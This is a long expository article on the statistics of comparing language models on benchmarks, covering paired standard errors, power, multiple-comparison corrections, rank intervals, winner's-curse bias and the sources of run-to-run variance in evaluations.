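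The rule is based on more than 100,000 pairs of models with similar scores. Wang found that a model's accuracy predicted the paired standard error well on most benchmarks. He explains this with a theory in which a model's success rates across questions follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is its average accuracy. Most questions are then either very easy or very hard for the model, and the question-sampling and run-to-run variances are each p(1 − p) / 2. If two models have the same success rate on every question, the question-sampling part cancels in the difference between their scores. The two run-to-run parts add up to p(1 − p), which is the total variance of a single model. The models in the example have less run-to-run variance than this theory predicts, so the rule overestimates their standard error.

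The rule can give a standard error that is too small or too large. On multiple-choice tests where models score close to random guessing, their errors are almost independent, so the standard error is closer to the unpaired one, about 1.4 times what the rule gives. On SWE-bench Verified, two results from a system called SWE-Fixer fall outside the usual pattern because the system applied a fixed filter instead of drawing another answer from the model. The rule comes entirely from benchmarks that score correctness, and Wang did not adjust for related questions.

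Wang argues that one error bar per model cannot, in general, give the right uncertainty for every comparison, because the uncertainty of a difference depends on the pair. Suppose two developers each have two models in the table. Models from the same developer disagree on 20 of the 500 questions, and models from different developers disagree on 100. The standard errors of the differences are about 0.9 and 2.0 points. Error bars small enough to combine to 0.9 within each developer's pair would also combine to 0.9 between developers, where the correct value is 2.0. A chart can still show single-score intervals, but readers need the question-level results or a table of pairwise standard errors to compare the models.

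### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

If one model were truly better by 3.2 points, its observed lead would fall below the 3.2-point threshold in about half of all repetitions, so the benchmark does not reliably detect differences of that size. The power of a test is the probability that it finds a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%. This requires a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time. Between two of the 20 models, the minimum detectable difference is therefore 4.6 points.

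Miller gives a formula for the number of questions that a planned comparison needs:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A² / R_A + σ_B² / R_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the question-sampling variance of the difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' run-to-run variances, and R_A and R_B are the numbers of runs. In Miller's example there is no run-to-run variance and ω² is 1/9, so detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. He concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. With the variances from the 20-model example and one run per model, detecting the same difference takes about 1,150.

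| Comparison on 500 questions | Standard error | Needed for significance | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run each | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| Paired, one run each | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Paired, five runs each | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Paired, unlimited runs | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

All values are in points and apply only to this pair of models. Another pair on the same benchmark would have different values. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, found that versions of a system that differed in one respect disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions, while versions that differed in another respect disagreed more often. With the same number of questions, a gain of 3.0 points in the first comparison was therefore stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points in the second.

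To plan an evaluation, researchers therefore need to estimate how often the models will disagree. Card and colleagues suggest estimating this from validation data or from earlier models. On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, agreement between pairs of models on validation questions had a correlation of 0.99 with their agreement on test questions. Card and colleagues also compared the minimum detectable differences of popular language tests with the improvements that papers had claimed. On MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases with 1,725 items, the minimum detectable difference was 1.6 points and the average claimed improvement was 0.6.

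Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. If one of the 20 models is truly 1 point better than another, and each is run once, its lead is significant only if it is observed to be at least 3.2 points. A paper that reports this significant lead would overstate the true advantage by a factor of three or more.

### Testing all 190 pairs

Twenty models form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If all the models were equally good and researchers tested each pair at the 5% level, they would expect nine or ten false findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less. To be significant, a difference must then reach 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96, which raises the threshold from about 3.2 to 5.9 points. The minimum detectable difference rises from 4.6 to 7.3 points.

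Researchers who plan fewer comparisons can use a lower threshold. If they decide before the evaluation to compare one model with the other 19, they need a gap of 4.9 points. If they pick that model after seeing the scores, or test only neighbours in the ranking, they can't correct for just 19 comparisons, because they used all the scores to decide which pairs to test. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, makes this point with nine models on the knowledge test MMLU. It corrects for all 36 pairs, although it highlights only the eight gaps between neighbours. Three of those eight gaps were not significant, even with 14,042 questions.

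The library uses Holm's method, which gives the same protection against false findings as Bonferroni's and is never stricter. It sorts the pairs from the strongest evidence to the weakest, tests the first at 5% / 190, the second at 5% / 189 and so on, and stops at the first failure. If 100 pairs have passed, the next one needs a difference of 5.6 points instead of 5.9. Tukey's range test, which accounts for all 190 differences coming from only 20 scores, would need about 5.8 points here. Bonferroni's method is therefore only slightly stricter than necessary in this case, and most of the increase in the threshold comes from making so many comparisons.

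The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among all reported findings to 5%, so a long list may include some false ones. This suits a table that readers use as an overview, but it protects less against a false claim that one particular model beats another.

Two models may still differ even if these tests show no significant difference between them. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls such pairs "unresolved", which is better than calling them equal. In the example, a true difference of 4 points would usually remain unresolved after correction.

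### Rank intervals

The corrected tests also give a range of plausible ranks for each model. If 3 of the other 19 models are significantly better than a given model and 10 are significantly worse, its plausible ranks run from 4th to 10th. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build intervals this way from paired tests with Holm's correction. An interval for one model requires correcting only for that model's 19 comparisons, but claiming that all 20 intervals are right at once requires correcting for all 190 pairs.

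The bootstrap is a seemingly simpler method that uses only single-run results, but it fails when models are equally good. The evaluator draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps all models' results on each drawn question together. The evaluator then ranks the models on the new set, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and notes how each model's rank varies. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. Intervals from paired tests contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases. The bootstrap fails with ties because it treats the observed gap between two models as their true gap. If two equal models happen to score 2 points apart, most resamples will put them in the same order again.

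*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by drawing fewer questions than the benchmark contains, for example 268 instead of 500. Smaller resamples are noisier, so accidental gaps between nearly equal models have less influence on the order. The paper applies the method to 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, but each came first in only about 30% of the resamples, while the third-place entry came first in 26%. Both leaders had 80% rank intervals from 1st to 6th.

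### The top score is usually too high

Luck is as likely to raise a model's score as to lower it, so it doesn't bias the score of a model chosen in advance. The highest of 20 scores is biased upward, because a lucky model is more likely to finish first. If all 20 models in the example had a true accuracy of 70% and the paired standard error were 1.6 points for every pair, the winner would score about 72.1% on average. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the usual confidence interval is also invalid for a winner selected this way, and they provide a corrected one.

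Real models differ in ability, which reduces the bias but rarely removes it. Xu and colleagues estimated the bias for the top position on 14 benchmarks. Their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 0.90 points, so the leaders' adjusted score was 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated bias.

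To check the correction, they repeatedly split each benchmark into halves, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score on the half used to pick it was too high by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7. The correction addresses the average bias but leaves most of the noise. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's typical error fell only from 2.0 to 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues used previously released responses, so their estimates don't measure how much of a winner's lead would disappear if the same model attempted the same tasks again.

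### Tiers instead of ranks

If the data can't separate neighbouring models, a paper can group them into tiers. Xu and colleagues start a tier with the top model and keep adding the next one as long as the rank intervals of all the models in the tier share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, this puts 13 entries in the leading tier with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals, so a paper that reports tiers has to state the confidence level.

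The boundaries between tiers are partly arbitrary. Suppose three models score 76%, 73% and 70%, and a difference has to exceed 4 points to be significant. The first model is significantly better than the third, but the second is not significantly different from either. Any division into tiers therefore has to separate two models that don't differ significantly or group two that do. Tiers are less misleading than ranks from 1 to 20, but a reader choosing between two particular models still needs their paired difference.

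### Averages over several benchmarks or languages

Suppose the researchers spend their money on four more benchmarks instead of four more runs. Model A leads model B by 6, 4, 1, 0 and −1 points on the five benchmarks, an average of 2 points. If each difference has a standard error of 1.6 points, the standard error of the average is 1.6 / √5 = 0.7 points, so the average lead is significant.

That calculation only supports a claim about these five benchmarks. If the benchmarks represent a wider range of tasks, the researchers have a sample of just five differences. The standard deviation of those differences is 2.9 points, so the standard error of their average is 2.9 / √5 = 1.3. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only five values, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. It runs from −1.6 to 5.6 points, so the researchers can't conclude that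 A would be better on other tasks. More questions or more runs on the same five benchmarks would barely change this interval.

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini demonstrate the effect with 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. When they counted every answer separately, each model had a single rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the rank intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. They also note that very large samples can make trivial differences statistically significant. To prevent this, an evaluator can test whether a difference exceeds a margin fixed in advance, such as 2 points.

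Scores can vary even more across languages than across subjects. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) tested four models on the same reading questions in 12 languages and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well its words matched the correct answer. A model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points across languages, while new attempts and resampled questions together produced a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.5 points on average within a language.

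They then compared six models that recognise names in text, using 61 datasets. With the datasets fixed, one model's lead of 2.0 points over another was 4.0 standard errors. When they drew 10 of the datasets at random each time, the same lead was 1.4 standard errors. Part of this drop comes from using 10 datasets instead of 61, so the 1.4 figure reflects the uncertainty a user with a few tasks should expect more than the uncertainty of the average over all 61.

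The choice of average can also change which model ranks higher. On the reading questions, two of the four models were close, and one ranked above the other in 75.5% of simulated repetitions with the ordinary mean but only 5.1% with the geometric mean, which penalises very low scores more heavily. Wang warns that averaging scores across benchmarks of very different sizes, such as MMLU with roughly 10,000 questions and HumanEval with 164, can give a noisier comparison than using MMLU alone. He suggests dividing the difference between two models' scores on each benchmark by its standard error, adding up the results and dividing the total by the square root of the number of benchmarks. This gives a single test of whether one model is better overall, but the result isn't in points and doesn't show how much better it is.

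## What experiments with repeated runs have found

A single run can't show how much of the variance in its score comes from the choice of questions and how much from randomness in the model's answers. Several research groups have repeated whole evaluations to find out. Some concluded that repetition barely improves a result, while others found a severalfold improvement, largely because they measured different things.

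### Single scores on programming problems

In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Sixteen models each wrote ten Python solutions to every problem, five with a detailed prompt and five with a short one, at a temperature of 0.3. LeetCode's judge tested the solutions. The researchers dropped one problem that had missing responses, which left 99 problems and 15,840 results.

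With the detailed prompt, models got the same result in all five runs on an average of 79.7% of the problems, which left little random variation for repetition to average out. The variance ceiling, the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance, had a median of 1.34 with the detailed prompt and 1.29 with the short one. These medians exclude two models that ran with inconsistent settings. The ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. Even unlimited runs would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

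The five runs also show that treating all the results as independent gives intervals of the wrong width. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of the problems, and pooling its 495 results gives an interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width is 18.2 points for problems of this kind in general and 4.1 points for these 99 problems. The median pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for problems of this kind in general and 1.96 times too wide for these 99.

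Even with five runs per model, paired comparisons did not establish which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The unresolved pairs include the top three models, which scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%. Zhou and colleagues did not correct for testing 15 pairs, but a correction could only have left more of them unresolved. Their bootstrap counts a little of the run-to-run variance twice, but a version without this flaw still resolved only three or four pairs. It is not surprising that so few were resolved, with 99 problems and gaps as small as 0.6 points between neighbours.

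The measurements cover one benchmark at one temperature, with models that wrote a program in a single step and used no tools. Some of the variation between runs may also come from LeetCode, because the same program can meet the site's time limit on one submission and exceed it on the next.

### Why repetition helps comparisons more

Wang studied differences between models' scores instead of single scores. He had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, which was enough to separate the variance from question sampling and the variance between runs precisely. For a typical pair of finished models with similar scores, the variance from question sampling was less than a quarter of the variance between runs, so repeating the runs could reduce the variance of the difference more than fivefold.

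The gain was larger for two versions of a model that started training from the same checkpoint, or saved state. On SWE-bench Verified, their question-sampling standard error was about one sixth of the run-to-run standard error, which implies a ceiling of about 37. The better version led by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and by 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints. Consecutive checkpoints are not exact repetitions, because the model changes a little between them, but they require no extra testing if the developer is already evaluating the model during training.

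A ceiling of 1.34 and a ceiling above 5 seem to contradict each other, but both can be true of the same data, because a paired comparison cancels much of the shared question difficulty and none of the luck. If the two models have equal variances, and c is the correlation between their success rates on the questions, then:

ceiling for the difference = 1 + (ceiling for one score − 1) / (1 − c)

| Correlation between success rates | Ceiling for the difference, if each score has a ceiling of 1.34 |
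|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.66 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | 7.8 |

At a correlation of 0.66, question sampling and luck contribute equally to the variance of the difference. At higher correlations, luck contributes more, and Wang usually found that it did. In his data, models with similar overall scores also tended to succeed on the same questions, so high correlations are common.

Temperature explains part of the remaining gap. Wang found that run-to-run noise tends to exceed question noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, whereas Zhou and colleagues used 0.3. Wang's CRUXEval results fit this pattern, with more question noise at the lower temperature. The questions also matter, because a benchmark full of problems that a model solves about half the time would have a higher ceiling than the LeetCode set, where most problems were either easy or impossible for a given model.

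Wang also reports that Llama models served with the software vLLM gave more repetitive answers than expected, probably because of faulty settings. An evaluator who used similar settings would underestimate the run-to-run variance of those models.

### Agents on long tasks

Agents take many steps, and each step depends on the previous ones, so a small random difference early in a run can change the result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, one of them zero, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation of the score between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.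 Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then led to different solutions.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, two runs of the same agent differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be luck, and recommend several runs for measuring small improvements. An ordinary error bar computed from a single run would have justified the same warning. One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview in the harness R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, which gives a single-run standard error of 2.1 points. This is larger than the 1.5 points they observed between runs because it also includes variation from the choice of tasks.

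The same agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt, but which tasks it solved depended a lot on luck. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and only 15.5% every time. Comparing 1.5 points with 2.1 suggests that about half of the variance in its score came from differences between runs. For Devstral-2 in the other harness, the share was about a quarter, close to the median for the LeetCode problems. Both shares are rough because each standard deviation was estimated from only ten scores.

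With fewer runs, the scores can agree by chance. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early agent for software repair, reports six runs with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The scores averaged 17.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.49 points, and the paper describes the variance of the average as relatively low. Its other figures suggest that scores vary more between runs than this. The agent solved 23.9% of the tasks when it had two attempts, 6 percentage points more than with one. The gain comes from tasks where the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. For a task with success probability x, the probability of this is x(1 − x), which is also the task's run-to-run variance. That variance therefore averages about 0.06 per task, and the standard deviation between runs should be √(0.06 / 300), or 1.4 points. Six independent runs with that standard deviation would agree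 as closely as these did only about 2% of the time.

### Reasoning strategies and contest ratings

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, tested 12 models, as well as ten strategies with one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A strategy is a procedure around the model, such as asking it once, taking a vote among several answers or searching through partial solutions. They repeated every configuration 30 times on six tasks, including mathematics, programming and writing sonnets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of the comparisons between single runs, and the best model beat its nearest competitor in 88%.

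A researcher who ran each strategy once would therefore have had almost a one-in-four chance of missing the better one. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging five runs of each would raise the chance of identifying the better strategy from 77% to about 95%. These percentages apply to one fixed set of questions, so they don't account for the possibility that the other strategy would do better on different questions.

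Potatmitis and colleagues also tried to reduce the variation. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable, and in several cases they varied more. Clearer prompts and better software for extracting answers raised the average scores but left the confidence intervals about as wide. In tests with ten runs per setting, more reasoning effort raised the cost without reliably changing the score or its variance. Variation did fall on an arithmetic puzzle when they replaced the model's own assessment of partial solutions with a perfect one. A wrong assessment early in a search compounds because it misdirects the rest of the search.

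Some scoring rules amplify chance differences between runs. Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rates participants by how they place against each other. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, calculated such ratings for five models on eight contests and ran the evaluation three times. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 in one run and 1503 and 1483 in the others, a range of 349 points. The range was 215 points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 29 for Kimi K2.

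In one difficult contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points. That one problem changes the average rating over eight contests by 169 points. A rating based on a few hard contests can therefore be much less stable than the share of problems solved. Three runs are too few to say that Kimi K2 is inherently more stable than the other models. Zheng and colleagues used test cases generated by language models because Codeforces does not release its own.

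### Faults shared by a whole run

LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks in which an agent must find and use the right software tools. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent on it 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. An ordinary 95% error bar for a single run with the average score would have extended from about 60% to 79%, which covers almost all of this range.

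The standard deviation is still unusual. For independent right-or-wrong tasks, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed the single-run standard error, and equals it only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Limit for independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite (*SWE-agent*) | 300 | 17.9% | 0.5 | 2.2 |
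| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, temperature 0.2 (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 500 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, temperature 1 (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 500 | 34.4% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, temperature 0 (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 500 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on LiveMCPBench (Vaghasiya and colleagues) | 95 | 69.4% | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The standard deviations and limits are in points. In the table, only LiveMCPBench has a standard deviation above its limit, and chance could explain the excess. If the true standard deviation were 4.7 points, 23 runs would give a standard deviation of 5.4 or more about 15% of the time.

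However, the limit assumes an extreme case. Tasks normally differ in difficulty, which lowers the variation between runs. If half of the variance came from such differences, the standard deviation would be 3.3 points, and chance could hardly explain 5.4. Either luck decided the result of most tasks, or something raised and lowered the scores of whole runs. The scoring makes luck a plausible explanation, because one model call writes new grading criteria for every task in every run and another judges the agent's work against them. Vaghasiya and colleagues note that their experiment can't separate the agent's variation from the judge's. An evaluator could use the results for each task to check whether the scores of whole runs shifted. This would involve estimating each task's variance between runs, calculating the standard deviation these variances imply for the total score, and comparing it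 with the 5.4 points.

A single-run error bar can't reveal a fault that affects a whole run. Suppose an outage turns 30 of the 350 correct answers in the 500-question example into wrong ones. The score falls 6 points, from 70% to 64%, but the standard error rises only from 2.0 to 2.1 points. The standard error measures how the question scores spread around that run's own average, which the fault has lowered.

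If such faults shift whole runs up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points, the true standard error of a single run is √(2.05² + 3²) = 3.6 points. Adding questions would reduce this error only slightly. With 5,000 questions, the formula would give 0.6 points, but the true standard error would still be 3.1.

The switch of DeepSeek R1 versions and the silent failures at traffic limits that Kapoor and colleagues reported can each affect a whole run. Wang points out that the training seed also changes a model's answers to all questions together. His formula for run-to-run variance therefore holds for random text generation but not for differences between training runs.

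Repeated runs reveal a shared fault only if it affects some runs more than others. Zhou and colleagues sent all five requests for each problem in the same batch. They found no systematic difference between the five runs, whose average scores with the detailed prompt were within 0.8 points of each other. But they acknowledge that this check could not detect slow drift, or a provider that stored an answer and returned it five times, which would make the model look perfectly consistent. They suggest recording the time of each request or mixing requests from different runs.

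The *ReasonBENCH* data gives a hint of how large shared shifts might be. In a breakdown of the variance of individual results, differences between whole runs account for 1.2% in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. Even shares this small can matter, because averaging over questions doesn't reduce a shift that affects all of them. In the 500-question example, 1.2% of the total variance of 0.21 would be a shift with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. But ordinary luck could also explain the 1.2%. About a quarter of the variance is unexplained, and luck of that size would make whole runs differ by this much if each task had only about 20 questions.

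### Judges that change their minds

When a language model grades the answers, its verdicts add variation to the results. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) isolated this variation by keeping the answers fixed. Two models answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers in both orders at temperature zero. Yorke then repeated the judging twice without changes.

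The candidate model's total scores in three runs were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved in the candidate's favour and 49 moved against it, so most of the changes cancelled out. Changes were most common where the judge had seen little difference. In a rerun, 43.4% of exact ties had a different outcome, compared with about 5% of prompts with a clear winner.

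A change of one point hardly affects a comparison with a much weaker model, but it can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring method, the three runs placed the same answers 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. Someone who uses the individual verdicts, for example to train another model, gets a different label for about one prompt in five.

A more consistent judge isn't necessarily a better one. When Yorke asked for a verdict without prior reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But the judge called 43.5% of the prompts ties, up from 18.5%, and the candidate's score fell by 4.1 points. Rerunning the judge with only one set of instructions would not have revealed this difference. In an earlier part of the study, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of the outcomes but changed the total by only 0.2 points.

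### Servers at temperature zero

Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents' scores varied between runs about as much at temperature zero as at normal temperatures. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the standard deviation was 1.0 points at both settings, but the average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, so the agent succeeded about a third less often.

Part of this variation comes from rounding. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four small models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.2 points on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and 1.0 points on MATH500. With 32-bit numbers,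 the standard deviations were 0 and 0.1 points.

The 9.2 points are partly a result of the benchmark's small size, since 30 coin tosses would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Still, rounding alone made the model's score on this competition about as variable as if a coin toss had decided each answer. The two reasoning models varied more than the two ordinary ones on AIME. They write longer answers and often have two almost equally probable continuations, so a rounding error has more opportunities to change the text. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit calculations for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero, and several runs at a normal temperature for those who have the resources.

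Repeating a run on the same machine can miss variation caused by the number format. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a small model processing one request at a time produced identical text on every repetition, but switching from one 16-bit format to another changed it. An evaluator who repeated the run only in the original format would have measured zero run-to-run variance.

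Users of commercial services often don't know which format they are getting. *Forty Questions* (2026) examined 104 access points for 14 open models on OpenRouter. Some providers declared formats from 4 to 16 bits, others did not state one, and prices for the same model differed up to thirtyfold. Repeated runs include some of the variation between providers if OpenRouter changes providers between requests. Fixing the provider makes the runs easier to reproduce, but the results then cover only that provider.

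The product people use may also differ from the model researchers test. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the closest versions available through the programming interface (API), and found that API scores did not reliably carry over to the chat systems. Providers generally don't reveal which exact model answers in the chat product, so the comparison can't show whether any difference in scores comes from a different model or from different instructions or settings for the same one. Repeated API runs would not reveal either cause.

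### What stays the same in every run

The computing resources available to an agent can affect its score. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic reports a 6-point difference between the setups with the most and least resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. According to ZenML's summary of the study, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic compared six setups. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented technical failures. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

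Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Agents ran out of time and hit errors less often than in version 3.0. The new limits remove a bias that repeated runs would not, because too little memory makes the score too low in every run.

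Errors in the tasks also persist. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and correcting them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points. The harness can matter almost as much. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

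| Source of variation | Measured effect | When repeated runs reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices by an agent | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points on 500 tasks, including any server effects (Bjarnason and colleagues) | In every repetition |
| Randomness in a judge | About 1 point in the total, 21.2% of outcomes (Yorke) | If the judge grades again |
| Processor type, number and batch size | Standard deviation of about 1 point on 500 problems and 9 on 30, for one small model (Yuan and colleagues) | If these differ between runs |
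| Instructions to a judge | 4.1 points (Yorke) | Never, if the instructions are fixed |
| Computing resources for an agent | 6 points (*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*) | Never, if the limits are fixed |
| Harness | 9.5 points for one model (*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*) | Never, if the harness is fixed |
| Defective tasks | Up to 12 points (Buchanan and colleagues) | Never |

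The effect sizes come from different benchmarks and models, and several are the largest that a study found, so comparing them doesn't show which sources matter most. To measure the effect of a factor that stays constant across runs, an evaluator has to change that factor deliberately, for instance by running a few models in a second harness.

A constant effect distorts a comparison between models only if it affects them differently. The corrections to Terminal-Bench raised scores but left the ranking of the 19 agents almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But on SWE-bench Pro, adding a search assistant to the harness reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

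## Estimating run-to-run variance on a small budget

After running each of their 20 models once, the researchers can calculate most of the error bars they need if they treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. They still don't know the run-to-run variance, which they need to predict how closely a rerun would reproduce a score and to decide whether more runs are worth buying. A complete second run would cost another $20,000, and each cheaper method depends on an assumption that may not hold.

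| Method | Extra cost in the example | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat some questions on some models | $2,400 | The repeated part resembles the rest | Models unlike the chosen ones |
| Borrow a published figure | None | Similar models, settings and questions | Another temperature, prompt or harness |
| Use next-token probabilities | None | The answer is one token, with no reasoning before it | Reasoning models and agents |
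| Pool the models in one statistical analysis | A few repeats and some expertise | The models vary around a common average | Very little data, when prior assumptions decide the result |

### Repeating a small part of the evaluation

A pilot repeats a random part of the evaluation on a few models. Suppose the researchers choose a weak, an average and a strong model, pick 100 of the 500 questions at random, and run each model four more times on them. This takes 3 × 100 × 4 = 1,200 attempts and costs $2,400, or 12% of the main budget. With the original run, they have five attempts per model on each of these questions.

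The models should cover the range of ability because the score of a model that solves almost everything or almost nothing varies little from run to run. The questions should be chosen at random because repeating only those that look uncertain would make the variance seem too high.

If a model makes R attempts at a question and a share p̂ of them succeed, the estimate for that question is:

run-to-run variance = R / (R − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

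The factor R / (R − 1) is needed because a few attempts scatter less around their own average than around the model's true success rate. Some software omits it by default, which halves the estimate when there are two attempts. With five attempts, a question contributes 0 if all results agree, 0.2 if one differs from the other four, and 0.3 if they split three to two.

Suppose one model, run five times on 100 questions, gets the same result every time on 80 questions, one different result on 10, and a three-to-two split on the other 10. Its average run-to-run variance is (10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.05. On the full 500-question benchmark, the standard error from run-to-run variance alone is √(0.05 / 500), or 1.0 point. The total variance from the original run is 0.21, so question sampling accounts for the remaining 0.16.

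The estimate of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.010, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.03 to 0.07. The run-only standard error is therefore probably between 0.8 and 1.2 points. Before the pilot, the researchers knew only that the run-only standard error was between 0 and about 2 points.

Spending the same $2,400 on one extra attempt at each of 400 questions per model would have reduced the standard error of the variance estimate from 0.010 to 0.0075. Attempting another question a second time usually adds more information than attempting the same question a third, fourth or fifth time. Several attempts per question are mainly useful for learning how success rates are distributed, for example how many questions a model solves every time.

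Zhou and colleagues tested how accurately small pilots estimate the variance ceiling, which is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce a score's variance. They estimated the ceiling from two or three of their five runs on a random half of the programming problems, then compared it with the ceiling on the other half. They did this 200 times for each of 14 models. The average error was 0.25 to 0.27 for two-run pilots and 0.18 to 0.25 for three-run pilots, depending on which runs supplied the comparison value. It was still 0.16 when they used all five runs on both halves, because the halves contained different problems.

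These errors are large compared with the possible gain, which is only the 0.34 above 1 for a median ceiling of 1.34. When Zhou and colleagues used all 99 problems, the 95% interval for a typical model's ceiling was 0.54 wide with two runs, 0.39 with three and 0.33 with five. A pilot can therefore show that repetition would help a single score only modestly, but not exactly how much.

### Why run averages waste information

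With several complete runs, run-to-run variance can be estimated more precisely from the variance within each question than from the spread of the runs' average scores. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions, with every result a coin toss. One method took the variance of the five run averages. The other calculated each question's variance across the runs, averaged it over the questions and divided by 100. Both are right on average, but over 10,000 simulations the first method's estimates had about 500 times the variance of the second's.

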